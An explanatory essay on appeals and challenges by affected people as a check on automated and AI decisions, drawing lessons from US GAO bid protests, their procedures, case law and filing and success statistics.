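# Appeals and challenges by affected parties as a check on AI decisions, with lessons from bid protests

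## What is a contestation channel, and when does it count as oversight?

A contestation channel is a set procedure that lets someone affected by a decision request a review by a person or body with the power to change the decision. Examples include appeals from a trial court, a student's request for a second marking, and bid protests, in which a company challenges the terms or the award of a government contract.

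Contestation channels are much older than computers, but the spread of automated decisions has given them a new use. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists sentencing, hiring, performance evaluation and loan applications among the decisions that algorithms now make or help to make. Australia's AI ethics framework includes contestability among its eight principles, and European data protection law grants a right to contest some fully automated decisions. These channels are attractive partly because an AI system can make more decisions than any staff of inspectors could recheck, while each decision affects somebody who may notice that it is wrong.

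*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out the sequence that Lyons and colleagues proposed for a contestation channel. The system produces a decision, and the organisation then notifies the person, tells them that they may contest it, explains the decision, gives them a way to lodge a challenge, and carries out a review. If any of these steps is missing, the channel fails at that point.

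### Explanation, recourse and audit

Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because her file shows an income of $30,000. An explanation gives her the reason for the refusal. Recourse is advice on how to get approved next time, which in her case means earning $5,000 more and reapplying. Now suppose the file is wrong and she already earns $36,000. The explanation is still accurate, but the advice doesn't help because she already earns enough. A contestation channel gives her access to someone who can correct the file and decide again. An auditor would test the model on many files, rather than start from her case, to see how often it errs and for whom.

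*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestation from recourse and justification. Recourse looks forward and assumes the past decision was sound, whereas contestation starts from the suspicion that it was not. Justification concerns whether a model is reliable and fair across a whole population. Experts assess this through validation, auditing and monitoring, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the institutions that use the model. When an individual contests a decision, the burden shifts to that individual, and the institution may have reasons to hide a mistake, since admitting one can damage trust in it or expose it to liability.

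Recourse and discrimination complaints also require different information, so advice written for one will seldom help with the other. Recourse depends on things a person can change, such as savings or work experience, while a discrimination complaint usually concerns things a person can't easily change, such as race or age.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more broadly. It defines a contestable system as one that stays open to human intervention throughout its life, during design and development as well as after a decision, and it counts third-party oversight among the practices that keep a system open in this way. That definition includes much of what Huang and Grote assign to experts. The narrower sense is better for a comparison with bid protests because it isolates what affected people can find by themselves.

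Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. The woman with the wrong income on file can probably meet both standards with a payslip. Someone who suspects that a hiring model marked them down for a disability may have grounds for a review but nothing close to proof. A channel that requires proof before granting a review will turn such people away, including those whose suspicions are correct.

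### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard terms for this kind of checking come from the study of the US Congress. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) responds to the charge that Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. It distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and it acts when they do. Congress may therefore still be exercising control even if it rarely patrols. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still offers this distinction to legislators and their staff as a way to think about the techniques open to them.

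Fire alarms appeal to overseers mainly because they cost little. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes an alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that the overseer gets free or nearly free. A patrol that inspects one decision in a hundred needs ten times as many inspectors when the number of decisions grows tenfold. With alarms, the people who receive the decisions do the searching. They have a motive to look because they bear the harm, and they often already know facts that an inspector would have to dig for, as a loan applicant knows her own income.

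Economists have made much the same case for courts. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that appeals use what litigants know about mistakes and cost little because the higher tribunal hears only a subset of cases. Appeals can therefore be a better use of money than improving every trial. Litigants' knowledge of mistakes also explains why the loser, not the higher court, starts an appeal. *Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reaches the same conclusion with a later model. In that model, whether a case deserves review depends on the chance of reversal, and the appellant has private knowledge of that chance.

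A second saving, at least in theory, comes from deterrence. A judge who expects a bad ruling to be appealed has reason not to make it, so the threat of appeal can improve decisions even when few appeals occur (Shavell 2006). *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) describes the same deterrent for agencies, and adds that Congress can favour the groups it wants to help by making it easier for them to complain.

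Complaints are "nearly free" only for the overseer, since complainants bear the fees, time and worry. Complainants also have a stake in the outcome, so Bawn warns that their reports are not necessarily credible. An overseer has more reason to believe them when complaining takes effort or money, when a false report carries a penalty, or when the complainant is known to want what the overseer wants. Too many complaints can also lead an overseer to ignore them. Cameron and Gordon cite a model of appeal courts by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, in which a dissenting judge signals to the Supreme Court that colleagues have strayed. If the judge's views are so extreme that they dissent over trifles, the Supreme Court may start to ignore their dissents.

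### Correcting a case and repairing a system

The Congressional Research Service defines congressional oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of agencies, programmes, activities and policy implementation. By that standard, a successful challenge to one loan refusal is a remedy but not yet oversight. Challenges become oversight if somebody with authority over the whole system learns from them what is going wrong and can compel a repair, or if the operator takes more care beforehand because reversals would hurt it. A judge may decide cases more carefully because they dislike being overruled, but reversals will change a scoring model's output only if they hurt the organisation behind it.

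Correcting one decision may not correct the system that made it. The bank's software might drop the earnings from every applicant's second job. The woman complains, a clerk corrects her file, and she gets the loan, but the software goes on dropping second incomes, and next month's applicants are refused for the same reason. Her case contained evidence of a systemic fault, a defect that produces many wrong decisions of one kind, but nobody looked for it.

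Proof about one person also does not settle the question for a group. Huang and Grote note that an applicant may show that the outcome would have been different if they were of another race, without showing that the model discriminates against their race as a whole. A model can also perform similarly across groups and still treat an individual unfairly.

### Who contests

A rational person will contest a decision when the expected gain exceeds the cost, or *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *B* is the value of a better decision and *C* is the cost of the challenge. Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant. Someone with an 80% chance of reversal should be willing to spend up to $800 in money and trouble, and someone with a 5% chance no more than $50. Any cost between those two figures would deter the weak claim but not the strong one.

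That sorting makes a complaint informative, as *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) explains. If complaining is very burdensome, nobody does it. If the burden is tiny relative to the possible gain, everyone who is refused complains, and a complaint no longer indicates a mistake. Prendergast's model needs only a tiny burden because it assumes that investigations never reach the wrong answer, so people who were rightly refused have nothing to gain by complaining. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the more often they err in a complainant's favour, the more worthwhile it is to pursue a weak claim.

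The formula also leaves out what must happen before anyone can apply it. The person has to know that a decision was made about them, suspect an error and be able to pay for a challenge. Someone who doesn't have $200 can't pay a $200 fee, even to pursue a claim worth $800. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US state governments using algorithms failed to notify people of decisions, explained them inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal. Going to court instead takes money, time and some knowledge of one's rights. Lyons and colleagues also cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the moderation of their content. Many had trouble with the process, often finding no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that the platform never answered.

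These losses multiply. In an invented example, if 80% of wrongly refused applicants receive a notice they can understand, half of those suspect a mistake, and half of those who do have the means to act, then only 20% contest the refusal, even though none of these rates looks scandalous by itself.

### Errors in someone's favour

A wrong refusal is an adverse error because it harms the person it concerns. When the error is favourable, such as a wrong approval, that person has every reason to keep quiet. Cameron and Gordon observe that students complain to professors about unexpectedly low grades from a teaching assistant but never about unexpectedly high ones.

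People who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to complain, and their silence both hides those mistakes and encourages officials to approve too readily. In Prendergast's model, an official gathers evidence about whether an applicant should receive a benefit and then grants or denies it. The applicant knows the truth and can complain. A superior investigates some cases, more often after a complaint, and the official pays a penalty if an investigation uncovers a mistake. Refusing is therefore riskier than granting, so an official who fears complaints enough will give people what they ask for. Prendergast shows that the superior's best response is to heed complaints less than they seem to deserve and to inspect more of the cases that nobody complained about. In the 1984 paper's terms, the superior adds patrols because the alarms distort the official's decisions. An organisation that judged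 an AI system by its complaints could produce the same bias by loosening the threshold for approval.

People rarely contest errors in their own favor, and how much this matters depends on whose interests the complainants share. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that feedback improves decisions when consumers and the overseer want the same outcome, and can make them worse when they do not, as with many public benefits. Government contracts are an exception to this silence, because a rival that may have wrongly lost a contract has a reason to challenge the award. But a bank's other applicants would hardly ever know about a loan it should not have made.

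### Ten thousand refusals

A hypothetical example shows what we can learn from a record of challenges. Suppose an agency's AI system refuses 10,000 applications, 500 wrongly and 9,500 correctly. Of the wrongly refused applicants, 20% contest the decision. Another 2% of the correctly refused applicants also contest, out of hope or misunderstanding. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones.

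| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Challenges | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| Reversals | 80 | 9.5 | 89.5 |

The contest rate, meaning the share of contestable decisions that people challenge, is 2.9%. The reversal rate, meaning the share of challenges that succeed, is 89.5 out of 290, or 31%. The system was wrong in 5% of refusals, so a newspaper report that it "gets it wrong almost a third of the time" would be misleading. It would be just as misleading for the agency to say that 97% of applicants accepted its decision, since 400 of those who didn't challenge it had a good case. The channel corrected 80 of the 500 errors, or 16%. It also turned nine or ten correct refusals into errors in the applicant's favour, which nobody will appeal.

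A reversal rate does not reliably move with the error rate. Suppose the agency introduces a simple online form, and the share of rightly refused people who contest rises from 2% to 10% while nothing else changes. There are now 1,050 challenges and about 128 reversals, so the reversal rate drops to 12%, although the system is as accurate as before and the same 80 wrongly refused people win. If the agency instead makes complaining harder, so that only 10% of the wrongly refused and 0.5% of the rightly refused contest, the reversal rate rises to about 43%, but the share of errors corrected halves to 8%.

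That share is the contest rate among the wrongly refused multiplied by the reversal rate among their challenges, or 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Neither rate can be calculated from the agency's totals of challenges and reversals, because those totals do not show which refusals were wrong.

A random audit, which checks decisions drawn by chance whether or not anyone complained, has the opposite strengths. In a random sample of 290 refusals, the reviewers could have expected to find 14 or 15 errors, about a seventh of the 100 among the 290 refusals that people challenged. But an accurate check of that sample would have put the error rate near 5%, and the reviewers could have drawn a second sample from the approvals.

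## How does a bid protest work?

To make a substantial purchase, a US federal agency usually publishes a solicitation describing what it needs and how it will judge the bids. Companies submit proposals, officials rate them on price, technical quality and any other factors the solicitation lists, and a contracting officer awards the contract. A losing company that thinks the officials broke the rules can protest. Companies can also protest the terms of a solicitation, but generally only before bids are due. According to GAO's *FAQs*, GAO had already been hearing protests for 60 years when the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 gave most of them their present legal basis.

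### From award notice to filing

An award notice explains little of the agency's reasoning. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.506 Postaward debriefing of offerors* (2026), part of the government's purchasing rulebook, entitles a losing bidder to a debriefing if it asks in writing within three days of the notice. The agency then explains the basis for its choice, if possible within five days of the request. On defence contracts above $150 million, the agency must also provide a redacted copy of its source selection decision, which records why it chose the winner. Civilian agencies have no such duty at a debriefing, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

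Under the regulations in GAO's *Reference Materials*, a company must protest an award within 10 days of when it knew or should have known the grounds for protest or, if there was a required debriefing, within 10 days of the debriefing. The limit for the automatic stay, which suspends work on the contract, is tighter. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 33 Protests, Disputes, and Appeals*, the agency must suspend work only if GAO notifies it of the protest within 10 days of the award or within five days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later.

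Suppose a company learns of an award on the day it happens, asks for a debriefing on day 3 and attends one on day 8. It can protest until day 18, but the stay applies only if GAO notifies the agency of the protest by day 13. GAO has a day to give that notice, so a careful company files by day 12. If it files on day 16, it still gets a full decision, but the winner can keep working in the meantime.

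Filing costs $500 and requires neither a lawyer nor a formal brief. Since July 2025, however, GAO has required credible allegations supported by evidence, a standard that *How to Avoid Dismissal Under GAO's Enhanced Pleading Standard* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, calls a "show your work" rule. Greenberg Traurig points out that a company that has had only a debriefing, or none, can find this standard hard to meet. Most of the evidence is in files the company will see only once the review is under way.

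### The automatic stay and the override

A company that files a timely protest at GAO gets the stay without having to do anything more. In an ordinary lawsuit, a company that wants to stop a rival from starting work has to persuade a judge that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest both favour a pause. The Congressional Research Service (2016) says the stay partly explains why GAO is a popular place to protest. Some companies value the delay for its own sake.

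An agency can override the stay. After an award, the head of the contracting office must personally find, in writing, either that going ahead with the contract is in the country's best interest or that the need is too urgent to wait for GAO's decision. Before an award, urgency is the only permitted ground. The agency must notify GAO first, but as the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* (2011) explains, GAO cannot block the override, which only a court can do.

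The Federal Circuit's *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (2026) settled what a company must prove in that court. Life Science Logistics ran warehouses for the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of medicines and medical supplies. It protested on November 20, 2023, after losing a ten-year warehouse contract to a competitor, and the stay took effect. On December 7 the General Services Administration, which had awarded the contract, overrode the stay. The company sued on December 13, and on December 21 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the override was arbitrary and capricious, meaning it lacked a reasonable basis.

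The government appealed, arguing that the company should also have had to satisfy the four-part test for an injunction. On April 15, 2026, the appeals court disagreed. It said that Congress had not imposed that requirement on protesters, and that the lower court had simply restored the stay the statute already provided. The judges also worried that if protesters had to pass the test, an agency could override a stay for no reason and leave the bidder with the difficult task of getting it restored.

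By then the dispute was long over. GAO had sustained the protest in February 2024, and the agency had withdrawn the override. The appeals court took the case anyway because a stay almost never lasts long enough for an appeal to finish. Protesters still have to show that an override was unreasonable, which is difficult. The law firm Pillsbury called the standard of review highly deferential when it discussed *Threat Tec*, a challenge to an Army override that the Court of Federal Claims decided in February 2026.

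### Opening the agency's files

The agency has 30 days from GAO's notice to file its report, which contains the contracting officer's account of the facts, a legal argument and the relevant documents, including the solicitation, the competing proposals and all the evaluation papers. From these documents, which make up the record, the protester's side learns for the first time how the officials rated each bid and what they wrote at the time. The protester can also ask for particular documents. The agency must then say whether they exist, which it will withhold and why, and GAO decides any dispute.

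GAO protects the prices and trade secrets in a competitor's proposal with a protective order, which lets lawyers see confidential material on condition that they don't show it to their clients. Lawyers who take part in a company's competitive decisions can't be admitted under the order. GAO can bar violators from practising before it or refer them for professional discipline. In *Marathon Targets*, a case summarised by Pillsbury, the Marine Corps accidentally sent a bidder its rival's technical evaluation. The bidder kept it, read it, shared it internally and used it in a draft protest. The Marine Corps disqualified the bidder, and the Court of Federal Claims upheld the disqualification in March 2025.

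A company without a lawyer can still protest, but it sees only a redacted version of the report. GAO reads the withheld material in private, which gives the company some protection, although GAO's lawyers then look for mistakes without help from anyone who knows the bid and wants to find them.

The protester has 10 days to comment on the agency's report. If it files nothing, GAO dismisses the protest, and if it doesn't rebut the agency's answer to one of its arguments, GAO dismisses that argument. The protester may also find unsuspected mistakes in the documents and add them as new grounds. GAO may then ask for more filings, hold a hearing (which is rare) or try alternative dispute resolution. In one form, called outcome prediction, a GAO lawyer tells the parties how the case is likely to end. In GAO's (2019) timeline, the agency reports by day 30, the protester comments by day 40 and GAO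 decides by day 100, or by day 65 under an express option.

At any point the agency can take corrective action, for example by evaluating the proposals again or amending the solicitation. GAO then usually dismisses the case. Otherwise GAO denies or sustains the protest and publishes its reasons, with confidential details removed. These decisions form a body of law that agencies and bidders can consult. GAO doesn't publish routine dismissals, and agencies don't report why they chose corrective action, so an agency can concede a mistake without any public record of what it was.

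### Three places to protest

GAO is the best known of three forums for bid protests. A company can instead complain to the agency that ran the competition or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims against the federal government.

| | The agency | GAO | Court of Federal Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The contracting officer or another agency official | Lawyers at an agency of Congress | A federal judge |
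| Time to a decision | Target of 35 days | Limit of 100 days | No fixed limit |
| Pause on the contract | Automatic if the protest is timely, unless the agency overrides it | Automatic if the protest is timely, unless the agency overrides it | Only if a judge orders one |
| Cost | Low; the procedure is informal | $500 fee; lawyer optional, but only lawyers see protected documents | Highest; a company needs a lawyer |
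| Power | Can change its own decision | Recommends | Can issue binding orders |

The agency is the quickest and cheapest forum, and the least independent. The contracting officer who made the award may also rule on the complaint. A protester can ask for a more senior official to decide it instead, and "when practicable" that official should have had no personal part in the purchase. Trying the agency first is also risky, because an agency protest doesn't extend the deadline for obtaining a stay at GAO. In June 2026 the council that writes the purchasing rules proposed making this route more useful by giving companies that choose independent review a redacted source selection decision and letting them add arguments based on it.

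The Court of Federal Claims is independent of both the agency and Congress, and it can order an agency to stop. In *GovCIO* (August 2025), another of Pillsbury's cases, the Internal Revenue Service had hired a firm without competition to scan tax returns and cited a presidential executive order to justify the urgency. The court rejected that justification. GAO says in its guidance that it usually resolves protests faster than federal courts do. A company that loses at GAO can still go to the court, but GAO won't hear a case already in litigation.

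### Who may protest

Only an "interested party" may protest to GAO, meaning an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest the award, or the failure to award, would affect. After an award, this generally means a company that could receive the contract if its protest succeeded, according to an archived GAO guide. A fifth-place bidder who attacks only the winner's rating would usually fail this test, because the contract would go to the second-place bidder. Taxpayers, the winner's employees and the soldiers who will use the equipment can't protest an ordinary award either, however badly a poor choice affects them.

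*Percipient.ai v. United States* tested how broadly the definition applies in court. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had hired the contractor CACI for a programme called SAFFIRE, which included developing software. Percipient sold commercial AI software that it believed could do the job, but it had never bid for the main contract. It complained that the agency had ignored a law favouring commercial products by failing to consider seriously whether CACI could use Percipient's software instead of building a program from scratch.

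The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case for lack of standing, the legal right to bring it. An appeals panel revived it in 2024, and then the full appeals court reheard it. Ward & Berry's *Federal Circuit, Sitting En Banc, Reverses Landmark Panel Decision on Bid Protest* reports that on August 28, 2025, the full court ruled seven to four that only actual or prospective bidders count as interested parties, and upheld the dismissal.

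A narrow definition keeps the number of challengers manageable and lets the winner know roughly who might sue. It also leaves some violations that no eligible company has much reason to challenge. CACI had no reason to object to being paid to write the software, and the companies that lost the main contract had little to gain from making CACI buy it elsewhere. If Percipient was right, the rule excluded the firm that knew the most about the mistake.

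### Reasonableness and prejudice

GAO and the court review whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable, followed the criteria in the solicitation and complied with the law. They do not score the bids again. Law360's *GAO Says Warranty Gaps Reasonably Sank $5M Roofing Bid* reports that GAO denied a Texas company's protest because the Air Force had reasonable concerns about whether the warranty covered hail and wind damage. GAO didn't have to decide whether it would have accepted the warranty itself.

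This restraint makes sense partly because the agency knows its own needs and has to live with what it buys, while the reviewers are lawyers who may know little about roofs or satellites. Ratings also involve judgement, so two competent panels could rank close bids differently without either making a mistake. If GAO rescored proposals, every narrow loser would have a fair chance of doing better the second time and a strong reason to protest. The drawback is that protests are much better at catching broken rules than poor choices. If officials apply the stated criteria evenly and write down their reasons, a mediocre decision will probably survive a protest.

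An unreasonable evaluation wins a protest only if it also caused prejudice, meaning that the protester might have won the contract without the error. The protester doesn't have to prove that it would have won. Suppose officials wrongly deny a bidder 3 points out of 100. If the winner led by 2 points at a similar price, the error could have changed the outcome. If the winner led by 20 points and was cheaper, correcting the score would change nothing and GAO would deny the protest. The prejudice requirement keeps agencies from having to repeat competitions over harmless errors, but it also means that a real violation can go uncorrected when the only company it hurt had no chance of winning.

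### What a winning protester gets

If GAO sustains a protest, it recommends a remedy to the agency, such as evaluating the proposals again, issuing a new solicitation, terminating the contract, declining to extend it, or awarding it in line with the law. A successful protester often wins only another chance to compete. Life Science Logistics, for example, protested three awards of the same warehouse contract, all to the same competitor.

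GAO can also recommend that the agency repay the company's costs of protesting and preparing its bid, but not the profit it hoped to make. For companies that aren't small businesses, the rules generally cap repayment of lawyers' fees at $150 an hour, so a large company can lose money on a protest even if it succeeds.

When GAO chooses a remedy, it usually considers how serious the error was, how much work the winner has done and what a change would cost. But if an agency overrode the stay by finding that performance was in the government's best interest, GAO must ignore the cost and disruption of undoing the contract. Otherwise, an agency could let the work continue and then argue that it had become too expensive to stop.

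GAO belongs to Congress and can't give orders to an executive agency. An agency that hasn't fully carried out a recommendation within 60 days must tell GAO why, and GAO reports every refusal to Congress. The court can stop a contract but doesn't always do so, even when it finds serious errors. In *Advanced Technology Systems* (July 2025), it found that the Navy had made irrational and prejudicial errors in awarding a maritime surveillance contract, but declined to stop the contract because of national security.

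### ATP Gov: a successful protest without a remedy

An Air Force solicitation for portable satellite terminals required them to track satellites automatically and to be certified for use on a military satellite network. A prospective bidder asked whether the terminals had to be certified by the time proposals were due, and the Air Force answered "Yes".

ATP Gov offered a terminal that met both requirements, for $300.2 million. Its rival iGov offered one for $180.2 million. The basic version of iGov's terminal was certified, but it needed modifications to track satellites automatically, and the modified version would need a new certification. The Air Force gave iGov the order and let it seek that certification afterwards.

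GAO sustained ATP's protest on December 12, 2024, because the Air Force had announced one standard and applied another. Although ATP's price was $120 million higher, GAO found that the error had prejudiced the company, which had a more capable terminal and would have offered it if it had known that certification could wait. GAO recommended that the Air Force either reevaluate the proposals under the published rules or rewrite the solicitation to match its needs and invite new bids.

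GAO (2025) told Congress that ATP had not protested within five days of its debriefing, so there was no automatic stay and iGov had kept working throughout. More than a month after the decision, the Air Force asked GAO to change the remedy. It identified no error of fact or law in the ruling, but argued that reopening the award would be costly and slow, and offered to repay ATP for preparing its proposal. GAO dismissed the request because it missed the 10-day deadline. The Air Force then refused to reopen the award, citing national security. It also withdrew its offer to repay proposal costs and agreed to pay only the costs of the protest.

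The Air Force's objection had some merit, because ATP was apparently the only bidder with a certified terminal, and applying the published rules would probably have meant paying $120 million more for equipment with fewer of the optional features the Air Force wanted. GAO replied that this resulted from the original mistake, since bidders who knew the real requirement could have made better offers. It added that the Air Force had raised the cost of reversing course by letting iGov continue for another month. A stay would have removed most of the argument about terminating work in progress, though it wouldn't have closed the price gap. GAO concluded that ATP had no effective relief and asked Congress to pass a private bill, a law that benefits one party, to repay ATP's proposal costs.

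Open refusals of this kind are rare. GAO reported only the Air Force's for fiscal 2025 and, in its report of November 23, 2026, none for fiscal 2026. Recommendations are therefore close to binding in practice, though an agency can carry out a recommendation to evaluate bids again and still choose the same winner. GAO also met every deadline in fiscal 2026, but it had extended some of them because a government shutdown closed its protest office for 43 days while 249 cases were pending. It added a day to the deadlines for each day of closure.

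### The European Union's standstill

Under the European Union's Remedies Directive of 1989, which the EU strengthened in 2007, a public body that has chosen a winner for a contract above the EU's value thresholds must generally wait at least 10 days after notifying the bidders electronically before it signs. This standstill applies even if nobody complains. If a bidder seeks review of the award in time, the body can't sign until the reviewer has at least decided whether to extend the standstill.

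Each member state chooses its own reviewers. Some use ordinary courts, while Germany sends first challenges to specialised procurement chambers. A reviewer that isn't a court must give written reasons, and a court or similar independent tribunal must be able to check its decision. Unlike GAO, these bodies can set an unlawful decision aside. Once the contract is signed, however, national law may limit a bidder to damages. The exception is for the worst breaches, such as illegally awarding a contract without advertising it, where the reviewer can declare the contract ineffective. An EU bidder who misses the standstill can therefore prove an error while a rival keeps doing the work, much as happened to ATP.

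## How many protests are filed, and how many succeed?

In fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, GAO received 1,688 cases. Protesters got some form of relief in about half of the protests GAO closed, but GAO ruled in their favour only 53 times. In the other successful protests, the agency took corrective action before GAO ruled.

| Fiscal year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
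| Cases filed | 1,897 | 1,658 | 2,025 | 1,803 | 1,688 |
| Cases closed | 2,017 | 1,655 | 2,041 | 1,706 | 1,737 |
| Merits decisions | 581 | 455 | 608 | 386 | 380 |
| Sustained | 85 | 59 | 188 | 61 | 53 |
| Sustain rate | 15% | 13% | 31% | 16% | 14% |
| Sustained, as a share of cases closed | 4% | 4% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Effectiveness rate | 48% | 51% | 57% | 52% | 52% |

These figures come from GAO's report for fiscal 2025, except for the sustained share of closed cases, which is calculated from the report's figures. Fiscal 2025 is the latest full year used here because fiscal 2026, which GAO reported on in November 2026, makes a poor baseline. GAO's protest office closed for 43 days that year, and parts of the government went without funding from mid-February to the end of April.

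### Three success rates for one year

In 2025, GAO decided 380 cases on their merits, meaning it ruled on whether the agency acted properly rather than dismissing the case for a reason such as late filing. It denied 327 and sustained 53, for a sustain rate of 14%. Those 53 cases were 3% of all 1,737 closed cases. The effectiveness rate, which counts every protester that got some relief from either a ruling or corrective action, was 52%.

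All three figures are correct, and people pick the one that suits them. Law firms that represent protesters have reason to prefer the largest. Jenner & Block put it in the title of its piece on the fiscal 2024 figures, *Government Contractors Get Relief in More Than Half of GAO Bid Protests*.

GAO's table has no row for corrective action, but the other rows allow an estimate. Of the cases closed in 2025, 1,676 were protests, and the rest were claims for costs or requests for GAO to reconsider a ruling. Applying the 52% to those protests gives roughly this breakdown:

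| How the protest ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action | about 820 | 49% |
| Sustained | 53 | 3% |
| Denied | 327 | 20% |
| Dismissed or withdrawn without relief | about 475 | 28% |

For every protester that won a ruling, then, about 15 got corrective action.

Corrective action also distorts the sustain rate, because agencies choose which cases to defend. Suppose companies file 100 protests, 40 of them over real mistakes. If the agencies voluntarily fix 35 of those mistakes, GAO rules on the remaining 65 protests and sustains five, a rate of 8%. If the agencies contest every protest, GAO sustains 40 out of 100, even though the officials made the same mistakes. A low sustain rate may therefore mean that agencies buy carefully, or only that they predict well which protests they would lose.

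Most protests end early. In a letter to Congress, GAO (2025) counted 10,945 "non-developed" protests and 5,797 "developed" ones between fiscal 2015 and 2024. The non-developed protests lasted 23 days on average, while an agency has 30 days to hand over its record. It seems that in most protests nobody outside the agency reads the full evaluation papers.

The share of closed cases that GAO decides on the merits has also fallen, from 29% in 2021 to 22% in 2025. *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2025) describes the 380 merits decisions of 2025 as the fewest in recent history. With fewer published rulings, the public now learns less from the average protest.

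### One procurement in 2023

The sustain rate rose sharply in 2023 and fell the next year because of one very large competition, rather than a change in federal purchasing as a whole. The National Institutes of Health ran the competition, called CIO-SP4, for information technology contracts that agencies across the government could use. It involved hundreds of awards, and disappointed bidders filed hundreds of protests. Jenner & Block attributes 318 of the year's 2,025 filings to it. Without them, there would have been 1,707 filings in 2023, and the total would have risen by about 5% in 2024 instead of falling.

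The effect on sustained cases was much larger. GAO sustained 188 cases that year, about 125 more than in the year before (59) or the year after (61). If all of those extra cases came from CIO-SP4, removing them from both the sustained cases and the merits decisions leaves 63 sustained out of 483, or 13%, which is an ordinary rate.

GAO counts cases, and one purchase can lead to many. Several losing bidders may protest the same award, and each may file a supplemental protest after seeing the agency's documents. The number of disputed purchases is therefore well below the number of cases, in ordinary years as well as in 2023. The same kind of mistake can produce 50 sustained protests if it harms 50 bidders, but at most a few if it harms one.

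### The fall since 2016

The number of protests roughly doubled from 2008 to a peak of 2,789 in fiscal 2016. Filings fell to 2,149 by fiscal 2020, according to GovCon Wire, and the 2025 total was 39% below the peak.

GAO says it cannot be certain why filings fell, but it suggests three contributing changes. The Department of Defense began giving losing bidders fuller debriefings, Congress raised the value above which companies can protest task orders (orders placed under an existing umbrella contract), and GAO introduced an electronic filing system with a fee. These changes could reduce filings even if agencies made as many mistakes as before. A better debriefing can persuade a company that it lost fairly, a higher threshold prevents GAO from reviewing some decisions, and a fee discourages claims of little value.

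Defence accounted for most of the fall. Between fiscal 2015 and 2024, all filings dropped by 32% and defence filings by 48%, while the defence share of cases shrank by about 13.5 percentage points. This implies that protests of civilian purchases fell by only about 10%. The filing fee applies to both civilian and defence protests, so it can't account for much of the gap. Debriefings are a more plausible explanation, because the Pentagon had to improve them and civilian agencies didn't have to. According to Pillsbury, industry representatives had already told researchers at the RAND Corporation that "skimpy" and "evasive" debriefings made protests more likely. The higher task-order threshold could also have contributed to the gap if it affected defence purchases more.

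The latest drop, 6% in 2025, may have a simpler cause. Covington (2025), another law firm, attributes it to an overhaul of federal purchasing early that year, which sharply reduced the number of contracts awarded and therefore the number of losing bidders who could protest.

If companies had mainly given up their weak protests, the effectiveness rate should have climbed as filings fell. It rose a little, from 48% in 2021 to 52% in 2025. RAND's researchers used the same reasoning on the earlier increase in filings. According to Federal News Network, they argued that a wave of frivolous protests would have lowered the rate, which had not fallen, and they thought companies might have become more willing to protest. The inference is sensible, but it assumes that agencies stayed equally willing to take corrective action. An agency that gives in to weak protests to save time would keep the rate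 up.

### Protests compared with contracts

Almost all government contracts go unchallenged. The main evidence is *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study ordered by Congress that draws on protest and contract data from 2008 to 2016 and on interviews with officials and companies. Defence protests at GAO rose from about 900 to 1,400 a year over that period. Companies still protested fewer than 0.3% of defence contracts, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2018). The study calls protests "exceedingly uncommon" and notes that they were much more frequent in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Federal News Network gives a higher upper limit of 0.6% for challenges at GAO and in the federal courts.

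GAO's estimate is several times higher than RAND's. In its 2025 letter, GAO calculated that companies protested at most 1.5% of defence procurements between fiscal 2020 and 2024. Defence protests had fallen by then, so the higher percentage must come from a smaller base. GAO handled roughly 850 defence cases a year in that period, which at 1.5% implies around 57,000 procurements a year. RAND's percentage implies a base of a few hundred thousand contracts. RAND probably counted many small orders that GAO left out, and few companies would pay a lawyer to protest those.

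Either way, only a tiny share of contracts is protested, but counting contracts understates how much of the government's spending is exposed to challenge. Companies have more reason to protest large awards than small ones, because the possible gain grows faster than the cost of filing. One protested ten-year warehouse contract may be worth more than a thousand unprotested orders for office supplies. Small purchases also attract protests, and Arena and colleagues suggested that Congress consider a faster procedure for protests of purchases under $100,000.

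Arena and colleagues also measured protests per billion dollars of defence spending, which corrects for large numbers of small orders. Fitzsimmons, in *A Year of Tension and Transparency*, puts federal procurement at more than $700 billion a year, so the 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025 amount to at most roughly 2.4 per billion dollars across the whole government. GAO's annual table contains no contract values, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the money was in dispute.

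### Protests in court

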